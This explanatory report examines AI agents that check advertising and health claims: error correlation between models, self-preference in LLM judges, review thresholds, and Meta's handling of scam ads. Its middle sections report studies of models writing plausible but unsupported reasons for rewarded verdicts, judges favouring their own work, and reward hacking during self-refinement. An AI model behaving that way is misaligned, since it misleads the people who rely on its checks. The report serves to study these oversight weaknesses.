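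Past decisions can help an AI model apply rules more accurately. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a confidence score instead of written text. Jev's accuracy on the same Reddit comments rose from 48.4 to 53.6 percent when it also received up to five similar comments with the moderators' decisions. The gain was 12 points in six large communities, which had more past decisions to draw on. A rival model, Laya, gained little or nothing. Advertising regulators also publish past rulings, which a checker of marketing claims could receive in the same way, though this test covered Reddit's rules and not advertising law.

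### Finding undisclosed advertising

Small models do well at recognizing ads on Instagram. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested three inexpensive models on 1,143 English posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands: 592 disclosed ads, 127 undisclosed ads and 424 ordinary posts. The researchers removed labels such as "#ad" from the disclosed ads, so the models had to recognize them from the rest of the text.

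The best result, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was an F1 of 0.93, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.93. Because 63 percent of the posts were ads, a checker that flagged every post would have scored 0.77. A simple statistical model based only on word and word-pair frequencies scored 0.88. The language models had a clearer advantage on the 95 posts that had divided the human experts or left them unsure, where the best F1 fell to 0.80 and the word-frequency model's fell to 0.57.

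Gemini found 93 percent of the undisclosed ads and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the ordinary posts. Suppose a regulator uses it on 1,000 posts, of which 100 are undisclosed ads. Gemini would flag 93 of the ads and 108 ordinary posts, so a little under half of its flags would be correct. That could still be very useful, because the regulator's staff would read 201 posts instead of 1,000.

Giving the models more legal detail did not reliably improve their verdicts. Gui and colleagues tried three prompts: one with only the names of the Dutch advertising codes, one with their full text, and one with the text and official explanations. GPT-5 nano found 87 percent of the undisclosed ads with the names alone and 76 percent with the fullest prompt. The researchers suggest that the models rely largely on patterns of promotional language learned in training.

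The test is also limited by its labels, however good the model is. Experts decided which of the posts without adequate disclosure were ads, without having the influencers' payment records, so a high score means that a model agrees with experts about what looks like advertising. Both could miss a paid post that reads like a friend's recommendation.

### Judging a claim against the evidence

Some published tests of health claims can't measure how often a model approves a claim it should reject. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) took claims from the official British and European registers but kept only those that regulators had authorized, so a model that approved every claim would have scored 100 percent.

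*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) used a more demanding test of 1,752 biomedical and health claims. Evidence supported 851 of them, contradicted 495 and did not address the other 406. The most accurate system was a small specialized classifier, which gave only a verdict and was right 60 percent of the time. Among models that also wrote out evidence, the best reached 54 percent after training on similar claims. The best without such training reached 48 percent, about what a checker would score by always answering "supported." Most of these models were small or medium-sized open models, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models would do.

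The results show that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right evidence. When Deka and Singh gave some models the correct evidence for each claim and asked only for a verdict, the models' average F1 across the three verdicts rose from 0.33 to 0.65. With abstracts from an automatic search of PubMed, a database of medical research, it rose only to 0.34. For claims whose source paper was known, the search included that paper in its top ten results only 22 percent of the time. An abstract can be on the right topic but contain no evidence about the claim, so a model that treats every related abstract as support will approve too many claims. Larkmoor's ingredient study could easily mislead such a model.

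Poor search results also reduced accuracy in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), which compared systems on four collections of claims. Two Llama models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given the correct evidence instead of the results of an automatic search. A leading proprietary model did worse with search results than with no evidence at all. The researchers conclude that searching limits these systems more than judging does.

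Searching for evidence is hardest when the claim and the evidence are worded differently. In one of the collections that Usmanova and colleagues tested, the claims are social media posts about climate change, and the evidence is 394,000 scientific abstracts that share few words with the posts. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 54 percent with no evidence to 35 percent with search results, about the same as random guessing. Advertising copy and clinical trial reports probably differ in a similar way.

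A strong model that scores well without evidence may already have the relevant scientific knowledge, but it may also be reacting to the wording. On the climate posts, a simple word-frequency model without scientific knowledge or evidence was right 60 percent of the time, which suggests that false claims in that collection tend to be worded differently from true ones. A checker that relies on wording would flag "miracle cure" but accept a sober description of a trial that never took place.

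A seller checking its own ads has an advantage over an outside fact-checker because it already has its studies. If Larkmoor gave its reviewing agent the full file, the agent could skip the search for studies, which caused most of the problems in these tests. However, as with POM's juice trials, the seller could leave out unfavorable studies.

### Explanations

A compliance employee who receives a flag needs to know the reason for it, and an advertiser who loses an ad will want to see the rule behind the decision. In the Instagram study, two assistants with legal training assessed explanations for 60 posts and found seven types of fault.

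| Fault | Example | Share of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No legal citation | The model gives reasons but names no provision | 28.6% |
| Unclear citation | It cites "Article 3" without saying which code | 20.7% |
| Misread provision | It cites an article on public morality as if it concerned disclosure | 8.6% |
| Mistaken clue | It takes a tagged friend for an advertiser | 7.4% |
| Invented law | It cites an article that does not exist | 2.6% |
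| Invented content | It describes a partnership with a brand the post never mentions | 2.4% |
| Contradiction | It argues that the post is an ad and then answers that it is not | 0.2% |

Giving the models the text of the codes reduced the first fault from about 80 percent of explanations to between 1 and 6 percent, and made invented law rare. The assistants also rated these explanations more helpful, at above 4 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.3 when the models had only the names of the codes. However, the added text did not consistently improve the verdicts.

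A senior legal scholar who read four explanations the models wrote from the fullest prompt was more critical, finding that they discussed irrelevant articles and did not work through the legal definition of advertising. The paper compares the explanations to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student." The models were among the cheapest on sale, and stronger ones might write better analysis.

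Larger models also fail to back up some of their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked 14 models from six companies to answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and support each factual claim with an exact quotation. The best, including GPT-5.4, fully supported about 75 percent of their claims. A claim without full support may still be true, but a reviewer would have to look it up. Ordinary software can at least check that a quotation appears word for word in the source, which would catch some invented evidence before a person sees it.

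Training can make explanations less informative even as verdicts improve. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained models on three of the company's moderation tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favor the ones that earn the highest reward. When the reward depended only on the verdict, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The rate of factual errors appeared to fall, but mostly because the shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

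Models first trained on worked examples kept the form of a full explanation, but they increasingly wrote plausible reasons for the verdict that training rewarded, whether or not the policy supported those reasons. Results improved when another model also graded the reasoning against a list of criteria, which raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 on one task.

### Which cases go to a person

If a checker returns a probability, its owner can decide how high that probability must be before the checker blocks an ad or sends it to a person. Meta's reported threshold for blocking suspected fraudsters, for example, is 95 percent. A threshold works only if the probability is informative, and in Meta's research it often was not.

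Liu and colleagues found that when 90 percent of a model's flags had to be correct, it caught only 5 percent of violations on one task. A model's written reasoning usually includes its conclusion, so the model gives its final answer a probability close to 0 or 1 even when the case is doubtful. No threshold on that probability can separate the doubtful cases from the clear ones.

The researchers changed the prompt so that the model gave an initial verdict, answered specific questions about the content, such as whether it contained a link, and then gave a final verdict. The share of violations it caught at the same precision rose from 5 to 59 percent. A company that sets such a threshold should use a sample with a realistic share of violations, because if half the sample is violations, far fewer than 90 percent of the flags will be correct on ordinary ads.

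Mazzoni and Failla tested whether Jev's confidence could identify the cases that people should review. Jev correctly classified 86.7 percent of posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe. Its confidence was at least 0.8 for 72 percent of the posts, and it judged 94 percent of those correctly, compared with only 67 percent of the rest. If a company let Jev decide the posts it was confident about, it would settle 719 of every 1,000 posts, with about 41 mistakes, and leave 281 for people to review.

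In the test on Reddit rules, the same confidence score was a much weaker sign of accuracy. Jev was right in only 68 percent of the cases where its confidence was at least 0.8. Laya was rarely that confident, and was right in 56 percent of those cases. A company can't rely on a threshold from another task or model without testing it on its own ads.

An agent's confidence also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake could do. Larkmoor could reasonably send every claim about replacing medication or monitoring to its compliance employee, even when the agent is confident.

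### How often human reviewers agree

Human experts also disagree about these cases. In the Instagram study, two experts first judged the 551 posts that lacked adequate disclosure. They were unsure about roughly 10 percent of the posts and agreed on 92.6 percent of the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74. Gui and colleagues' results imply that Gemini matched the final labels on about 89 percent of all 551 posts, including those the experts found difficult. A cheap model therefore came close to the experts' level of agreement on this task.

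Agreement was lower when people judged evidence or reasoning. The two assistants who looked for faults in the legal explanations had an alpha of only 0.37 on the ten posts they both assessed. Usmanova and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure) of 0.33 for the people who labeled the evidence in one collection of climate claims. When two people reexamined a sample of the systems' errors, their kappa was 0.55. Some of the AI errors counted in these tests may therefore come from wrong labels or from cases with no clear answer. Usmanova and colleagues treat differences of less than about five points between systems as too small to interpret.

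More expert labels would help, but they are slow to produce. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, and new expert reviewers then need a couple of months of training before they produce a few hundred labels a week. Reinforcement learning reduces the number of labels needed to train a checker. On some tasks, a few hundred examples worked as well as tens of thousands did with ordinary training. A company still needs separate expert labels to measure how often the trained checker is wrong.

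Even the most qualified readers can disagree widely about implied health claims. In the POM case, the administrative law judge and the Commission's majority agreed on 26 of 43 items and disagreed on the other 17. Because a checker could agree with only one of them on each of those 17, no AI checker's average agreement with the two could exceed about 80 percent.

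## What is lost when the writer and the checker share a model

Larkmoor's reviewing agent earns no commission, so it doesn't have the financial reason an affiliate has to approve a doubtful claim. But it runs on the same model as the drafting agent. If that model wrongly treats the ingredient study as proof about the capsule, it may both write the false claim and approve it.

A shared error is a mistake that the producer and checker both make because they have the same model, training data or instructions. It needs a different remedy from a conflict of interest. Larkmoor could hire an outside reviewer on a flat fee and still have the shared error if the reviewer used the same model. Switching to an unrelated model would leave the conflict in place if the marketing director decided how strict the new checker should be.

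Agents that share a model may lack the same fact or misread the same study. A model may also rate a text more highly because it resembles what the model would have written, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

### Two checks that fail together

Suppose Larkmoor publishes a claim only if two checks both pass it, and each check misses 20 percent of false claims. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 20 percent of the false claims that got past the first, so only 4 percent get past both. In general, if each check has a miss rate of *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

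share of false claims that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The correlation between the two checks' misses is 0 if a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if both miss exactly the same claims. If each check misses 20 percent of false claims, then out of every 100, 4 would reach buyers at a correlation of 0, 12 at 0.5, and 20 at 1, where the second check catches nothing the first missed.

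Dividing the formula by *m* gives the chance that the second check misses a false claim that the first has already missed, which is *m* + *r*(1 − *m*). At a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 60 percent, three times the second check's ordinary miss rate. An agent that rereads its drafts before submitting them removes the false claims it can recognize, so a reviewing agent with the same model receives the ones the first agent missed. The model's miss rate on its own claims will therefore probably be higher than the rate measured on other people's claims.

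### How often different models make the same mistakes

Switching vendors does not fully solve the problem, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

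In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families a task closer to checking claims. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges with an average correlation of *r* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

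The strongest recent models may share even more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-miss formula gives a similar figure, 7.4, for two judges that are each wrong 8 percent of the time and have the same error correlation.

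*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but these figures need more caution. The paper measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, even forecasters with nothing in common would have correlated errors.

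Other evidence favors using a different vendor for the checker. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly answered wrong in the same way. These models differ in size as well as vendor, and the figure counts only mistakes that both models repeat, so it doesn't contradict the higher figures for other pairs.

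Shared mistakes are hard to catch if the models are also confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is small, but a checker that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would probably not send errors like these.

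### Whether models favor their own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles and then choose between summaries without being told who wrote them. Each model tended to prefer its own. If two models each choose their own summary over the other's 60 percent of the time, at least one of them is favoring itself. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing better, their self-preference rose along with that ability.

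Current models also favor their own answers to medical questions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then had every model rank all eight answers to each question. To separate bias from quality, it compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average, with gaps from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap was about the same when the paper counted both models from one company as a family, so using a vendor's smaller model to check its larger one may not help much.

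Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results don't show whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them. A judge can also rank an answer highly and still give it a low score. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. If answers needed a minimum score to pass, Terra might have been the strictest judge of its own work.

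*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the closest test to claim checking. Twelve models judged whether outputs followed specific rules, and ordinary software supplied the correct verdicts. The paper divides the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient with its own. For simple writing rules, such as a ban on commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few were clearly different from 1.

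The results for computer code were much more uneven. GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the code tests correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as other models' failing code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and for Qwen 3 235B it was 0.8, which suggests no bias. GPT-5's ratio may reflect misunderstanding more than favoritism, because a model that misreads a programming problem will write the wrong program and then judge it by the same misreading. If GPT-5 checked marketing claims this way, it could score very well overall and still pass a large share of the false claims it wrote.

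A checker can also be related to a writer through training data, since many developers train small models on a larger model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate "student" models on each set of answers, and then had the three large models judge the students. For each pair of judges, they measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. For example, if a judge gave its own student a 62 percent win rate and the other judge gave that student 38 percent, the average would be 50 percent and the excess would be 12 points, or 24 percent of the average.

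With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, the average excess was 24 percent for one type of student and 28 percent for another. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both. A seller that buys a compliance model from a specialist firm could therefore be buying a student of the model that writes its ads, and may have no way to find out because vendors often don't disclose their training data.

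### When the bias disappears

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from other judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for a different factor, which is that a model often can't judge anyone's answers well on questions it gets wrong itself.

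Researchers took questions on which a judge model's own answer was worse than the alternative, and measured how often the judge still chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative, and asked the judge to choose again. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90 percent of the apparent self-preference remained after this swap. When they repeated the news-summary experiment with this control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer showed any bias toward themselves. Some larger models still did. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was 20 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

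This is good evidence against the idea that models favor their own work, but it doesn't make self-checking safe. If a model can't judge the questions it gets wrong, it will be a poor checker of its own mistakes whether or not it favors itself. Larkmoor's capsule claim could get past the reviewing agent even if a human copywriter had written it. Using a checker with different weaknesses might help, but hiding the author's identity would not.

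*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave most choices one of two adjacent scores, self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

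Judges rated the same choices about 0.4 points higher when told "your own selection" than when told that another language model had made them, even if the label was false. Ansari and colleagues found that naming the author of every answer slightly reduced self-preference, so the effect may depend on the kind of label. A seller can avoid any effect from labels by not telling the reviewing agent who wrote the draft.

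### Catching one's own factual errors

Self-checking is more useful on some tasks than others. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers. They measured a checker's value as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from another family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

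Recent reasoning models may gain little from checking their answers afterward because they already check themselves while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of their answers. All the models gained less on questions of fact than on logic puzzles and mathematics. A finished Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but deciding whether an ingredient lowers blood sugar takes the same knowledge as writing the claim correctly. Unaided self-checking is therefore poorly suited to health claims.

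### Revising until the checker approves

When Larkmoor's reviewing agent rejects a line, the drafting agent rewrites it and tries again. Suppose the reviewing agent misses 26 percent of violating drafts, as the Capital One detector described earlier did, and its errors on five rewordings of a false claim are independent. It then has a 22 percent chance (0.74⁵) of rejecting all five, so at least one version passes 78 percent of the time, even though the reviewing agent is no less accurate than before and the drafting agent isn't trying to deceive it.

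In practice, the checker's errors on similar wordings will be correlated. That protects buyers here, because a checker that rejects a claim for its substance will probably reject every version of it. If the five versions always passed or failed together, the chance would stay at 26 percent. Revision is most dangerous when the checker's verdict depends on wording. It might reject "clinically proven" and accept "backed by clinical science" even if no trial supports either.

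The main objection is that feedback may lead the drafting agent to correct the claim. If the reviewing agent explains that nobody has tested the capsule, the drafting agent may drop the blood sugar claim and advertise the price, which would be a success. The outcome depends on how often a rejection leads to a correction rather than a rewording. The table follows 100 false claims through up to five versions each, with a checker that misses 26 percent of them and makes independent errors.

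| What happens after a rejection | False claims that reach buyers |
|---|---|
| The seller discards the claim | 26 |
| The writer always corrects the claim | 26 |
| The writer corrects it half the time and rewords it otherwise | 41 |
| The writer only rewords it | 78 |

With the same checker, revising rejected ads lets through at least as many of these false claims as discarding the ads would, but it leaves the seller with a lawful ad more often.

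In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays five times. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores kept rising while human readers' scores leveled off and then fell. Human readers did agree that grammar and punctuation improved, so some of the feedback worked. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and today's models are much stronger than either.

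The judge's scores clearly differed from the human readers' scores when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but the difference was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay without its history gave scores close to the human ones. Larkmoor could do the same at little expense by having a fresh instance of the model, with no record of the earlier drafts, make the final decision.

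Larkmoor would have to keep and count the rejected drafts to find out whether its loop corrects claims or only rewords them. Suppose it starts with 900 lawful claims and 100 false ones, and on the first version the checker passes 26 of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the lawful ones. Then 881 claims pass, and 3 percent of them are false. If the writer only rewords rejected claims, and the checker's errors are independent from one version to the next, about 16 claims pass on the third version, and 14 of them are false. If the writer instead corrects false claims after the first rejection, nearly all the claims that pass on the third version should be true.

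Somebody then has to compare the claims in both groups with the trial reports, because the reviewing agent has already approved all of them. Until Larkmoor has done this, it could send any claim that was rejected twice to its compliance employee.

### Choosing a second checker

The next table applies the joint-miss formula to correlations from the studies above, assuming each check misses 20 percent of false claims. None of the correlations comes from marketing claims, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact percentages.

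| Pair of checks | Correlation | False claims both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent checks | 0 | 4% |
| A leading model and a small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% |
| Two people (Kohli) | 0.08 to 0.16 | 5% to 7% |
| Two models from different families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |
| Two models from the same family (Kohli) | 0.44 | 11% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% |
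| Two checks that always agree | 1 | 20% |

When the writer and checker share a model, rewording the checker's prompt alone does little to make their errors differ. When Kohli rephrased the instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the average correlation between the nine models stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Telling the checker to be skeptical may therefore make it stricter without making its mistakes different from the writer's. Adding the full trial report to the prompt is more promising, since it gives the checker information the writer may not have used.

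The evidence supports a modest benefit from using a checker from a different vendor. In Kohli's test, the correlation was only 0.05 lower between model families than within them, and the three most similar pairs each paired models from different families. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The low correlation between leading and small models is of limited use because the small models chose the wrong response about a third of the time. A checker that weak would raise many false alarms if it could block ads on its own.

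Larkmoor can measure how much the two models' errors overlap instead of guessing from the brand. It could give both models 200 claims that an expert has found to be false. If each model misses 40, and 24 of those are the same claims, then both miss 12 percent of the claims and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. A candidate checker that misses 50 claims, only 15 of which the writer's model also misses, would be a better second check despite its lower score.

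Larkmoor could add a human reviewer, since people appear to make more varied mistakes than models do. The table's range for two people comes from Kohli's estimate that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100, which ignores any habits that particular people share, so the true correlation may be higher. The range also describes two people, while Larkmoor would pair a person with a model. Human experts often disagree about implied claims, as they did in the POM case, and one employee can't read everything. That employee would be most useful on claims that depend on reading a study correctly, where Larkmoor's two agents are most likely to share a mistake.

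These checkers won't help if they start from the same false information as the writer. If the marketing director's instructions to both agents describe the capsule as "clinically tested," a model from another vendor may accept the description, and so may a busy employee who reads the same brief. The checker should get the trial reports from whoever ran the trials rather than rely on the writer's summary.

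## How an advertising platform decides which suspect ads to block

If Larkmoor's two agents let a false claim through, the advertising platform makes the next check, using different information. It will rarely have seen a trial report, but it knows how old the account is, who pays for it, what else it has advertised and how many users have complained. Platforms use this information mainly to judge whether an advertiser is a fraudster, and they earn money from the suspects they don't block.

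The most detailed evidence on these decisions comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories, with replies from Meta spokesperson Andy Stone.

### From submission to appeal

Horwitz tested Meta's review in November 2025 by asking people in ads whether they wanted to earn 10 percent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year. Opening an ordinary account takes little more than a name, a birthdate and an email address or phone number. Horwitz instead bought access to Chinese advertising agencies' accounts from resellers, for $30 or less per account, and told the resellers that the ads would break Meta's rules. Meta's system blocked the ads in Taiwan and Singapore, which both require platforms to verify advertisers.

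Before Horwitz submitted the ads, a Meta feature called Advantage+ offered to improve them and generated ten variants, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system." The original had only asked a question, so it was the AI that claimed that a nonexistent investment was proven. Horwitz turned the variants down, so the test doesn't show whether Meta's review would have caught that claim. The original ads began to go live within 20 minutes, and more than 20,000 people saw them.

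Before advertisers bid for ad space in an auction, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each one is committing fraud. At 95 percent or above, Meta bans the advertiser. Below that, a suspect can still bid but may have to pay more to win. Meta's personalization system tries to match ads to people's interests, so someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more scam ads.

Users can report an ad, but Meta has not always acted on user reports. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of the roughly 100,000 valid reports that users filed each week about fraudsters messaging them. Those reports were not about ads, and Stone said Meta has since greatly expanded the staff who work on scam ads.

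The last step is an appeal, which corrects only wrongful blocks and account suspensions. Honest sellers have good reason to appeal these, but an advertiser whose ad is wrongly approved won't complain, and the people the ad deceives may not find out for months.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the estimated probability that an advertiser is dishonest, *B* the cost of blocking an honest advertiser and *H* the cost of leaving a dishonest one. Blocking is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Leaving the advertiser alone is a mistake only if it is dishonest, so the expected cost is *pH*. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

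*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If blocking an honest advertiser and failing to block a fraudster are equally harmful, the platform should block anyone who is more likely than not to be a fraudster. Meta's threshold of 95 percent makes sense only if blocking an honest advertiser is 19 times as harmful as failing to block a fraudster.

Suppose Meta accurately scores 1,000 advertisers as 90 percent likely to be fraudsters. About 900 of them are fraudsters, and all 1,000 keep advertising. Blocking the whole group would also close the accounts of about 100 honest firms.

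This is an interpretation of the bar, since Reuters did not report how Meta chose 95 percent. The true ratio could be lower if the scores are inaccurate. For example, if only 80 percent of the advertisers scored at 95 percent were fraudsters, Meta would be acting as if *B* were four times *H*.

For comparison, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the precision of the company's content enforcement at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means roughly one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. With a 95 percent threshold, even the least certain bans would be wrong only one time in 20, if Meta's estimates of certainty are accurate. Meta has some reason to be more careful with bans, because losing an account hurts a business more than losing a post hurts most users.

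A high bar is particularly weak against new accounts, which have little history to score. A banned advertiser can reset its score by returning under a new account. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 fake Facebook accounts created in bulk and left dormant. Because the accounts did almost nothing, they produced none of the behavioral signals that Meta's classifiers normally use. Meta found them partly because their Hindi names were combinations a native speaker would be unlikely to choose.

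New accounts are also the best argument against a low threshold for blocking. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70 percent of its newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. If most of those were scams, a threshold of 40 percent would block every new advertiser, including the honest ones. Stone said that Meta routinely disables bad new accounts, some on the day they are created.

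### Whose losses count

The threshold depends heavily on whose losses are counted in *B* and *H*. In this invented example, blocking an honest advertiser costs the platform $950 in revenue and goodwill, and costs the advertiser another $950 in profit. A dishonest advertiser costs the platform $50, mostly in complaints, after subtracting what it pays for ads, and takes $2,800 from users.

| Losses counted | Cost of blocking an honest advertiser (*B*) | Cost of leaving a dishonest one (*H*) | Block above |
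|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's | $950 | $50 | 95% |
| The platform's and users' | $950 | $2,850 | 25% |
| The platform's, users' and honest advertisers' | $1,900 | $2,850 | 40% |

Counting users' losses lowers the threshold for blocking an ad from 95 to 25 percent, and counting honest advertisers' losses as well raises it to 40 percent. These figures are hypothetical, but any platform that ignores users' losses will set its threshold too high from the public's point of view, unless something else offsets the omission.

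Fines are one way to make a platform count those losses. According to a November 2024 document, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that posed a "higher legal risk," such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. The document concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. In another document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. If fines were the only cost of leaving a scammer alone, *H* would be negative and Meta would lose money by blocking anyone. Meta does block scammers, so it must be counting other costs too. Stone said the company fights scams because users and legitimate advertisers don't want them, and denied that its policy was to act only when forced.

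Fines did change Meta's calculation in Taiwan, where regulators told the company it would have to pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff worked out that the fines would exceed its total profits there, and it hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent. Verification can't be credited with the whole drop, because Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and a portal where citizens could report them. Meta's tests in places that required verification found an immediate drop of up to 29 percent, but they also found that its systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead.

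The European Union could impose a much larger fine. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission's criticisms include weak detection of fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and inadequate tools for reporting them. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Three days before the announcement, the Commission had made Meta's promise to provide a reporting tool within two clicks binding, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026).

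A platform can also lower *B* by handling appeals faster. Suppose a wrongly blocked seller waits 19 days to get its account back, and each day does as much harm as leaving one dishonest advertiser alone. Then *B* is 19 times *H* and the threshold is 95 percent. If the platform restored the account in a day, *B* would equal *H* and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Fraudsters can appeal too, so the reviewers would have to be accurate as well as quick.

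### Strikes, revenue limits and written rules

Under other rules in the documents, Meta would not block a small advertiser until it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

The threshold formula gives no reason to treat large accounts more leniently. An advertiser that spends 100 times as much brings in more revenue, but if it is dishonest, it also reaches more victims. If *B* and *H* both rise a hundredfold, *B* / (*B* + *H*) stays the same. A better defense of leniency is that large advertisers run more ads and will collect more mistaken flags. Five hundred strikes on 100,000 ads is 0.5 percent, while eight strikes on ten ads is 80 percent. This would justify counting strikes as a share of ads, but not setting a higher limit for accounts that spend more.

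According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team vetting suspect advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of company revenue. Reuters calculated that this was about $135 million for the first half of the year. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge wrote to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

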